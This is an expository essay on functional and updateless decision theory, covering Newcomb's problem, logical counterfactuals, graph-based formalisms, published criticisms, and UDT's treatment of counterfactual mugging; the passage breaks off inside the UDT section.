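# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory: Logical Counterfactuals and Values That Are Not a Single Number

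## What are functional and updateless decision theory for?

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice. They give rules for picking an act when the result depends partly on things the chooser doesn't know. Their inventors were unhappy with the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), mainly because of what those theories recommend when someone else can predict the choice. An agent who follows FDT or UDT asks what her decision procedure should return, rather than simply which act to perform, given that every copy of that procedure and every good prediction of it will match.

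The new question leads to different choices in several well-known puzzles. It also requires both theories to use a strange kind of "what if", which causes most of the technical problems in the subject.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

All four theories share one piece of machinery. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, so someone who maximises expected utility would swap it for a sure $190 but not for a sure $170. (Dollars stand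 for utility in the examples below too, which avoids a lot of fuss about how much a second million is worth.)

The lottery's probabilities are fixed. Acts are harder, because what people do can change what is likely to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste if he is going to pass the exam, and equally a waste if he is going to fail, and so decides not to study. His mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more probable. The formula therefore needs, for each state of the world s, the probability of s *if* the agent does a:

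EU(a) = sum over states s of P(s if a) × U(outcome of a in s)

Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about that "if".

EDT interprets P(s if a) evidentially, as the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a), which is the confidence the agent would have in s after learning that she had done a. The best act is then the one she would most like to learn she had done. CDT interprets P(s if a) causally. The agent lets the act and its effects vary, holds everything else fixed, and picks the act whose effects are best in expectation. One event can be evidence for another without causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. For the student, the two interpretations agree, since studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. They differ when an act is a sign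 of something good that it does nothing to bring about.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

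| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. With these prizes, she would do the same for any accuracy above 50.05%.

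A CDT agent starts from the probability p that the million is already there, which her choice can't change. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The table shows the same reasoning, since the lower row beats the upper row in each column, which decision theorists call dominance.

Readers who find the predictor far-fetched may prefer the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Two people who reason in exactly the same way, and know it, sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice doesn't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperation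 would be strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

A CDT agent typically leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and an EDT agent with a million. Causal theorists accept this, but reply that the predictor pays people for being irrational, which is no argument for irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a subtler form of the reply, in which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand and still irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose.

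In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of the FDT paper, Schwarz (2018) explains that the two sides judge different things. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it, while Schwarz, who would take both boxes even if both were transparent, judges the act by what it gains in the agent's actual situation. The two sides agree about the payoffs, so more payoff calculations won't settle the dispute.

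### One box, and smoke

On Newcomb's problem alone, EDT looks like a perfectly good recipe for getting rich. The smoking lesion is the usual counterexample. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. An EDT agent, on the standard reading, refrains, because lighting up would be bad news about the lesion, even though abstaining protects her from nothing. (Some defenders of EDT reject this reading.)

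Yudkowsky and Soares want to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but it isn't obvious that any one principle supports both choices. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't do both. In each problem, something outside the agent's control has already settled whether she gets the million or its equivalent, and she decides only whether to take a further thousand. Nozick had already challenged one-boxers, in his original paper, to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the lesion.

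Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, took up the challenge by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the prediction, because doing so causes the million to be there. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking puzzle, chewing gum replaces smoking and a gene replaces the lesion. She has no reason to bind herself to abstaining from gum, because that doesn't lower her chance of illness. So the two puzzles differ even by CDT's own standards. This doesn't show that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are closed, which causal theorists deny, but it is a good reason to doubt that anyone who smokes must also two-box.

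For Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor differs from the lesion because it has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. They say that two things subjunctively depend on a function when its output determines both. The agent's act and the prediction both depend in this way on her decision function, but the lesion doesn't. Under FDT, the agent should choose the output of her decision function that leads to the best expected outcome, taking into account everything that depends on that function.

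| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | defect | smoke |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | refrain (standard reading) |
| FDT | one box | cooperate | smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT does better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver expects payment afterwards.

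### If the sum had come out differently

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, even if different people built them to different designs and no signal passes between them.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper argues that this connection isn't an ordinary physical one. In its example, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are set to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor, so you know every physical fact about both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication. A trustworthy person tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might well pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar ticket on the Neptune screen showing 669,168. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if *both* happen,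 even though it would be worth about $25 if the screens were independent. You are missing a fact of arithmetic that both screens depend on.

If a cosmic ray had struck the Mongolian calculator, its screen might have shown the wrong number, and the calculator on Neptune would have been unaffected. This is an ordinary counterfactual. A logical counterfactual, or counterpossible, has a logically impossible antecedent. For example, it seems natural to say that if 678 × 987 had come to 669,168, both screens would have shown 669,168, even though the product is 669,186 in every possible world.

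An FDT agent needs a logical counterfactual whenever she chooses. Her decision function is a fixed piece of mathematics, so it has only one output for a given input, just as a multiplication has only one product. If that output is "one box", then asking what would happen if it were "both boxes" is asking about something impossible. She still has to answer, because otherwise she would have nothing to compare one-boxing with. When she imagines the different output, she also has to imagine the prediction changing with it.

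CDT partly shares this problem. A CDT agent who considers one-boxing is also imagining something that a CDT agent never does, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, notes in a footnote to *New paper*, its announcement of the FDT paper. But she can treat her act like the calculator hit by a cosmic ray, changing only the act and its effects. Standard tools for causal reasoning handle that well enough. FDT must also change everything that depends logically on the decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of how to do this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full statement of FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms. This matters because real twins and predictors rarely run exactly the same program as the agent.

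### Where the theories came from

UDT joins two ideas, whose separate histories Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The first is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, instead of waiting for an observation and then choosing the best act. They credit this idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended it in 1994. The second is to consider what would happen if the output of the decision algorithm were different, and not just the physical act. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at this idea independently. Gary Drescher was also a forerunner; his 2006 work supplied the variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

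The ideas came together on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records that Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging that March. In the puzzle, a predictor asks you for money after you lose a coin toss. Had you won, it would have paid you a far larger sum, but only if you are the kind of person who pays when you lose. On 13 August, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes UDT without yet using the name. Dai pictured the agent as a program with access to its own source code, and asked what would follow from each possible output in every computation that depends on the program. The theory is called "updateless" because the program never explicitly revises its probabilities in response to what it observes. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* later described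 the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs, the beliefs it holds before any observation.

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a summary of his timeless decision theory (TDT), *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The 2010 paper worked this out with causal diagrams that have extra nodes for the results of computations. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT, and the 2020 version of their paper, in *The Journal of Philosophy*, brought FDT to academic readers. The theories are more alike than their names suggest. The 2017 FDT paper mostly compares single acts, for simplicity, but a footnote gives the preferred formulation, which compares whole policies, as UDT does.

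### When value is not one number

All of this assumes that value is scalar, with one real number per outcome. An agent who gives health a utility of 4 and wisdom a utility of 8, and adds them, values a life with both at 12. Vector value keeps the entries separate, so that life is worth (4, 8). One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (5, 8) dominates (4, 8), but (6, 5) and (4, 8) don't dominate each other. A scalarisation is a function that turns the list into one number, and different scalarisations can rank the same options differently. Adding the entries puts (4, 8) ahead of (6, 5) by 12 to 11, while taking the smallest entry puts (6, 5) ahead by 5 to 4. Preferences are incomplete when some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. Someone torn between medicine and music may still be torn after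 a small rise in doctors' pay, even though the rise would have settled the choice if the two careers had been equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists incommensurable goods among the four major challenges to expected utility theory, whose standard axioms require every pair of options to be comparable. FDT and UDT, as originally formulated, inherit that requirement because the agent calculates an expected utility for each possible output or policy and picks the largest. Can an agent still use logical counterfactuals to choose the output of its own algorithm when its outcomes have lists of values, or when it can't rank some of them at all?

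## How does functional decision theory imagine its own algorithm answering differently?

A CDT agent evaluates an option by changing her act in a model of the world, while an FDT agent changes the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output. The two methods differ by a single line in a worked example, and most of the difficulty with FDT comes from deciding what depends on the output.

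### The scribe and the pink calculator

Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples to distinguish subjunctive dependence from causation and correlation. In the first, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her note depends on the calculator causally and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so their colours are merely correlated.

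Two calculators working on the same sum will agree even if neither affects the other and they share no common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but calculators on opposite sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. A predictor who is right only 99% of the time has an imperfect model of the agent, which weakens the dependence without removing it.

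Two examples from Soares and Levinstein show that the definition is harder to apply than it looks. In the first, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on what her algorithm returns. In the second, Death wants to meet a traveller and consults an appointment book that reliably lists where she will be. Although the book computes nothing, Soares and Levinstein hold that its entry depends on her decision procedure, since the book lists Damascus only because her procedure outputs the decision to stay there.

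So dependence seems to require that the track record would have been different if the function's output had been different. A good record isn't enough, and computing the same function isn't necessary. This requirement is a reasonable test, but it is itself a logical counterfactual, so it can't also explain what logical counterfactuals are.

### Where each theory makes the change

The formulas for CDT and FDT both use the do operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about causes. Suppose an agent has a probability distribution P over some variables and a graph G whose arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it. The operation do(Act = a) sets the variable Act to a, follows the arrows out of Act, recalculates each variable it reaches and leaves all the others as they were. Write V for the value of the outcome, E for expected value and x for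 what the agent has observed. The two rules are then:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The CDT agent intervenes on a variable for what her body does, while the FDT agent applies the same operator to a variable for what FDT returns, given this model and this observation. The FDT agent's graph has arrows from that variable to her act and to any prediction of it, so the intervention changes both.

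The two formulas also use the observation x differently. A CDT agent conditions on it (the term "Obs = x"). An FDT agent uses it to select the variable she intervenes on, so if she had seen y instead, she would intervene on FDT(P, G, y). This difference doesn't matter in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it matters a lot in Parfit's hitchhiker, where what she sees depends on a prediction about her.

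Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred not to use the graph. Their first version of the rule uses an operator called "true", which takes a sentence of logic and adjusts P to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds. The operator could be used to express the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if, counterfactually, the twin prime conjecture were false. An FDT agent would then choose the action a that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)), and she would need only her beliefs to do so.

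Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't define the operator for supposing that a function returns a different output. Ordinary conditioning can fail because it divides by the probability of the condition. If the function in fact returns "one box", the sentence "this function returns 'both boxes'" is a logical falsehood, and an agent who knows all the logical facts gives it probability zero. An intervention avoids the division by overwriting a variable, but someone has to specify which other variables change as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make the graph that specifies this an input to the theory.

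CDT also needs a graph as an input, but its users know a good deal about how to get one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment that would work in principle. An experimenter finds agents similar to you who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random so that no predictor could foresee them, and records what happens. For FDT, nobody knows of an experiment that would show what happens when every copy of a program returns a different answer. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that inferring the structure of these dependencies from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

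The formula also refers to itself, since the name of the variable FDT(P, G, x) mentions P and G, and both contain the variable. This is harmless because an agent can have a variable for a result she hasn't worked out yet, just as someone can write "let n be the number of primes below a million" before counting them. A finite object can also contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938. Programmers call this technique quining, after quines, which are programs that print their own source code.

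### Newcomb's problem, line by line

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as aids to intuition, and cites Soares and Levinstein among recent users of them. His remedy is to state an equation for every variable, and to define an intervention as deleting one equation and putting a constant in its place. He applies this to EDT, to CDT and to a new theory of his own, but FDT can have the same treatment. For Newcomb's problem the equations are:

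- F := the output of the agent's decision function
- Act := F
- Prediction := F with probability 0.99, otherwise the other option
- Box := full if Prediction is "one box", otherwise empty
- V := the contents of the opaque box, plus $1,000 if Act is "both boxes"

A CDT agent who considers taking both boxes replaces the second line. F, Prediction and Box stay the same, so she always finds that taking both gets her another $1,000. An FDT agent, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona, replaces the first line instead.

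If Fiona sets F to "one box", the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and if she sets F to "both boxes", it is full with probability 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box.

An EDT agent gets the same two numbers by conditioning. (The FDT paper misprints Fiona's first number, $990,000, as $999,000.) The methods differ when the agent is already sure what she will do. An EDT agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't condition on taking one, because that event has probability zero, so she takes both. Fiona overwrites F, so her earlier confidence in either answer doesn't affect her choice.

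A common objection is that Fiona can follow this reasoning herself, so she knows that she will take one box and is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Why doesn't she take the other thousand as well? Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her confidence that the box is full depends on F being "one box". She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time, but when she considers taking both boxes, she has to suppose that F is "both boxes", and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

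This shows that Fiona's reasoning is stable, so she won't talk herself out of it at the last moment, but it doesn't show that she is using the right hypothetical. A causal theorist can agree that she reasons this way and still say that she is leaving $1,000 behind when the million is probably already in front of her.

### Changing the function instead of its output

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) expresses the impossible supposition algebraically. An agent with decision function f facing problem x asks what would happen if f(x) = c, when in fact f(x) = b.

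An agent might try to avoid imagining something impossible by asking what would happen if she made her decisions using a *different* function, since an agent could run other software. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory like this, FDT′. An FDT′ agent goes through a list of candidate functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the best one. Her own function, d, does the searching but isn't on the list.

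Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has modelled d. She compares a candidate that always takes one box with a candidate that takes both. If she leaves the prediction as it was, the second gets $1,000 more, so she reaches CDT's answer again. To get the answer she wants, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d behaved like whichever candidate she is considering. But d is a fixed function, and supposing that it behaves differently is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

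Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either the claim or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow class of such questions, mostly about how other people's predictions would change. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because a mathematician considering an open conjecture doesn't know which supposition is impossible, while Fiona may know what she is going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is closer to her position. It seems sensible to say that elliptic curves would have had different properties if Fermat's last theorem had been false, even though the theorem has been proven.

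### Every "what if" has its own dominance principle

Yudkowsky and Soares think the dominance argument for taking both boxes implicitly relies on a theory of counterfactuals, because it compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

An FDT agent can also define one output as dominating another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, holding fixed the dependencies between her function and the rest of the world. In Newcomb's problem, the link between her output and the prediction is one of those dependencies, so switching from one box to two makes her worse off. One can even define dominance by conditional expectation, as in EDT, and then refraining from smoking "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem.

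Soares and Levinstein built a case that sharpens the disagreement. Death, a perfect predictor, has gone to wherever he expects you to be tomorrow. If you are somewhere else, you live forever, which is worth $1,000 to you. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or you can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on Olympus, you get a conversation with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

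| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

The bottom row is worse than both others in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules out the climb. The CDT agent goes to one of the cities and dies there with nothing. An FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on her output, so she considers only the three cells where she and Death meet. Those are worth $0, $0 and $500, so she climbs.

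A perfect predictor makes six of the table's nine cells impossible in practice, so it is hard to feel that the two cities are better. But using the example to refute causal dominance requires assuming that those six cells are irrelevant, which is what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance is not a neutral way to compare theories, and prefer to judge them by the utility they achieve. Sjölander objects to that standard too, because people who say that one theory outperforms another often don't define good performance.

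### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except for its minus signs. When the ordinary calculator shows 5, the foreign one shows –5, and vice versa. If "–" has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If the convention there is reversed, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. The physical processes are the same on either reading, and MacAskill thinks the choice between readings is arbitrary. If he is right, it is also arbitrary whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, so FDT gives no definite advice even when the predictor simulates her.

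He anticipates the reply that a good theory of computation will settle such cases. Most accounts allow one physical process to implement many computations at once, because physical states can be mapped to computational ones in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

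Abram Demski, who defends FDT, conceded much of this in comments on MacAskill's essay. He called the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals a big challenge, and agreed that a successful account must not bring in the economy. But he added that the probabilities in a Bayesian model are partly up to the modeller, and that logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way. He also thinks that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs facts about which computations are happening, whatever they think of Newcomb's problem.

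*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a more practical reply. A pragmatic FDT agent starts from the act that CDT recommends, then searches for processes in the world that match her own decision process. She works out what she could gain by acting on each match, weighted by her confidence in it, and departs from CDT only if some match offers a gain. Two functions f and g match if a reversible relabelling r of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so that r(f(x)) = g(r(x)) over the range that matters. MacAskill's calculators match because r adds or removes a minus sign, and nobody has to decide what the sign means. The agent can ignore the economy because no one has found a match there that she could exploit.

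This handles the calculators well, but it is less clear that it eliminates counterpossibles, as the proposal promises. A single choice between two options is a very small function, and some relabelling will match it to anything with two states, including a lesion that is either present or absent. Relabelling therefore can't separate predictors from lesions, so the proposal also requires the agent to have evidence that the other process varies with her decision. It justifies ignoring a gene that correlates with two-boxing on the grounds that she would need to see the gene change depending on what she decides before taking it into account. That is sensible, and she can look for such evidence with ordinary tools such as randomised trials, but she is still asking what the other process would have done if her own had gone differently.

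### When the predictor changes a little at a time

MacAskill's other objection is that FDT lets a tiny change in a physical process change what is rational, which he finds implausible. Suppose a process, something like the lesion, makes people take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. An FDT agent treats this as a mere statistical regularity and takes both boxes. But if the process gradually becomes more complicated and more like a person making predictions, at some point FDT has to recommend taking one box instead.

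Demski replies that every expected utility theory has flips of this sort. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can change which act the theory recommends. CDT's recommendation can also flip when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal structure than in another.

Whether that reply works depends on how the payoffs change near the flip. In Newcomb's problem, let δ be the amount by which changing the function's output from "both boxes" to "one box" would raise the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 × δ and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever δ is above 0.001. If δ grows smoothly as the process becomes more like a predictor, the advice flips where the two acts are worth the same. An agent who slightly misjudges where that happens loses almost nothing, so this is the kind of flip Demski considers harmless. But if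 dependence is all or nothing, a trivial change in the machinery raises δ from 0 to 0.98 and the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000, which MacAskill would be right to find odd.

FDT therefore has to treat dependence as a matter of degree. Soares and Levinstein already ask for a measure of similarity between algorithms. Nobody has a general rule for partial dependence, but one of Demski's examples suggests how it might work. A predictor guesses from nationality alone, and 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. A Scot who read the tale and imagines deciding differently should perhaps imagine the rest of that 10% deciding differently too, which may or may not change the predictor's guess.

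*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the theory's advice changes with the predictor, and explains this by changes in the agent's opportunities. She should take both boxes against a predictor who knows only her nationality, and usually against a shrewd human with good instincts, but one box against a predictor that actually simulates her. The paper adds a further change in the advice. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box when simulated and both when real.

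### Six theories from one graph

MacDermott and colleagues show how much of FDT's behaviour comes from its strange counterfactuals. Their mechanised causal graphs give each ordinary variable an extra parent, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. For a decision, this extra parent is the agent's decision rule, or policy. An accurate prediction depends on this rule, so the graph needs no arrow from the later decision back to the earlier prediction.

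They then sort theories in two ways. An evidential theory conditions on the act, a causal theory intervenes in a model of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a model that also includes logical dependencies. Each kind can be updateful, where the agent chooses an act after conditioning on what she has observed, or updateless, where she chooses a rule without doing so. In the table, "transparent Newcomb" is the version in which the agent sees that both boxes are full before she chooses.

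| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without using logical counterfactuals. Her policy physically exists before the predictor examines it, so changing the policy causes the prediction to change. Of the three problems, only the twin prisoner's dilemma requires a logical intervention. When two players' policies are compiled from the same source code, physically changing one compiled policy doesn't change the other. To imagine both policies changing, an agent has to imagine the code itself compiling differently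 wherever it runs.

The row for updateless EDT is more awkward for FDT because it matches FDT's row exactly. Updateless EDT needs only conditional probabilities, which an agent can estimate by watching others, so it has no epistemic problem. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two differ only in problems many philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, the case for FDT's graph surgery depends less on the choices it produces than on whether it gives the right reasons for them.

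### Making the procedure run

Topper wrote code in which FDT agents compete with followers of the other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. One can also treat the theory as a search over programs. The agent's situation is then a program, env, that takes a policy as input and returns a payoff. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, env runs the policy twice, once for the agent's move and once for her twin's. With the payoffs used earlier, env(cooperate) is $1,000,000 and env(defect) is $1,000, so the search returns cooperation. The CDT agent's intervention corresponds to an extra line that overwrites her own move after both calls have finished.

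This version has no do operator and no impossible suppositions, since each candidate policy really is a different program. But comparing it with FDT′ reveals an assumption. The agent who performs the search is none of the candidates, and her real twin is running the search too. By writing env so that the twin's move comes from whichever candidate is being tested, the programmer assumes that the twin's behaviour changes with the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same assumption into the arrows of the graph. The program makes it easier to see, but someone still has to know where env should call the candidate.

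*Operationalizing FDT* identifies an ambiguity in the graph surgery that doesn't arise with Pearl's operator. In a causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet, but in a graph with logical arrows she can. The hitchhiker who has reached the city has already observed that the driver rescued her, although the rescue depends on whether her algorithm outputs "pay". If she keeps that observation while she imagines refusing, refusing seems to have no downside. To pay without having made a prior commitment, she has to forget the values of everything downstream of her algorithm's output before she sets that output.

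The agent must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead into the variable. Suppose she has proved that she will either burn $10 or die soon, but not both, and that burning the money has no influence on her death. She keeps the $10 if she cuts the incoming arrows, but burns it if she only forgets and then conditions. *Operationalizing FDT* tentatively proposes cutting them. Its recipe begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent revises until it fits her probabilities. It ends with a rule that she never updates on her observations, because an agent who counts the choices of all her copies as her own would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

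## How does updateless decision theory choose without updating?

When a UDT agent observes something, she chooses the response with the highest expected utility by her prior, counting every part of the world that depends on the response. Usually this leads to the same act as updating would. The two methods can recommend different acts in cases like counterfactual mugging, where someone rewards the agent in one possible world for what she would do in another.

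### Programs, histories and a "mathematical intuition"

Dai's program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he calls S, receives a string X containing all the agent's memories and sense data, and returns a string Y, which is her decision. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the ingredients formally:

- a list of programs, which are the possible worlds she cares about
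- for each program, the execution histories it might have (a history is a full record of what the program does when it runs)
- a utility function U, which gives one number to each combined history E, a list with one history for every program
- a "mathematical intuition" M, which gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X

For each possible output Y, the agent calculates

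EU(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total.

In this scheme, a physical universe is a program that calls S as a subroutine. If S returns Y instead of Z, whatever happens next in that program may change. What happens in a program that doesn't contain S can also change if it contains a related program, such as a differently written one that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. The scheme represents twins and predictors as related programs of this kind.

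M plays the same role as the graph in FDT, and Dai assumes that the agent has it. He calls the treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and offers expected utility as a placeholder. Some later versions of UDT use a search for proofs instead. He also leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Why the agent can skip the update

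The agent doesn't know which program is her universe, and she hasn't worked out exactly how each program will run. M covers her uncertainty about how the programs run, and U covers her uncertainty about which one is her universe. If what she wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U can be a weighted sum of how well things go in each, with the weights as her prior.

Suppose X is the observation that it is raining. In some programs S never receives this input, and nothing else depends on what S would return if it did. Those programs add the same amount to EU(Y) for every Y, so she can ignore them. A Bayesian would set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest to sum to one. This scaling doesn't change which output is best, because it multiplies all the remaining totals by the same positive number.

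Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes up, so a perfect score is zero.

Her answer q after seeing one red ball matters only in the half of all possible runs that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. So q contributes ½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)] to her expected score, which is highest when q = 4/9. A Bayesian would give the same answer, because updating removes the ½ but doesn't change which q is best. If the agent answers every history this way, her expected total score is about −7.98, compared with −10 if she ignores the draws and always says ½. A UDT agent therefore learns from experience in every sense that affects her behaviour,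 although her prior never changes.

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) explains when the equivalence fails. In an ordinary one-player game, the path depends only on chance and the player's moves, so a player who forgets nothing can safely update and work backwards from the end. Updating causes trouble when the path also depends on what the player *would* do on seeing X, whether or not she ever sees it. A program in which S never receives X can then still depend on what S returns for X, so an agent who sees X and sets that program's probability to zero ignores something relevant to her choice.

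### The mugging in numbers

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) centers on such a dependence. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that a fair coin came up tails and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

Dai models the case as a program that runs once for each side of the coin, with each run weighted ½. (His version swaps heads and tails.) The agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", she ends the tails run with nothing and the heads run with $10,100, which averages $5,050. If S returns "refuse", she ends both runs with $100. Paying averages $4,950 more, so she pays.

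Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose that outputting "pay" raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by δ. Paying then gains ½ × $10,000 × δ and costs ½ × $100, so it is worthwhile whenever δ is above 0.01.

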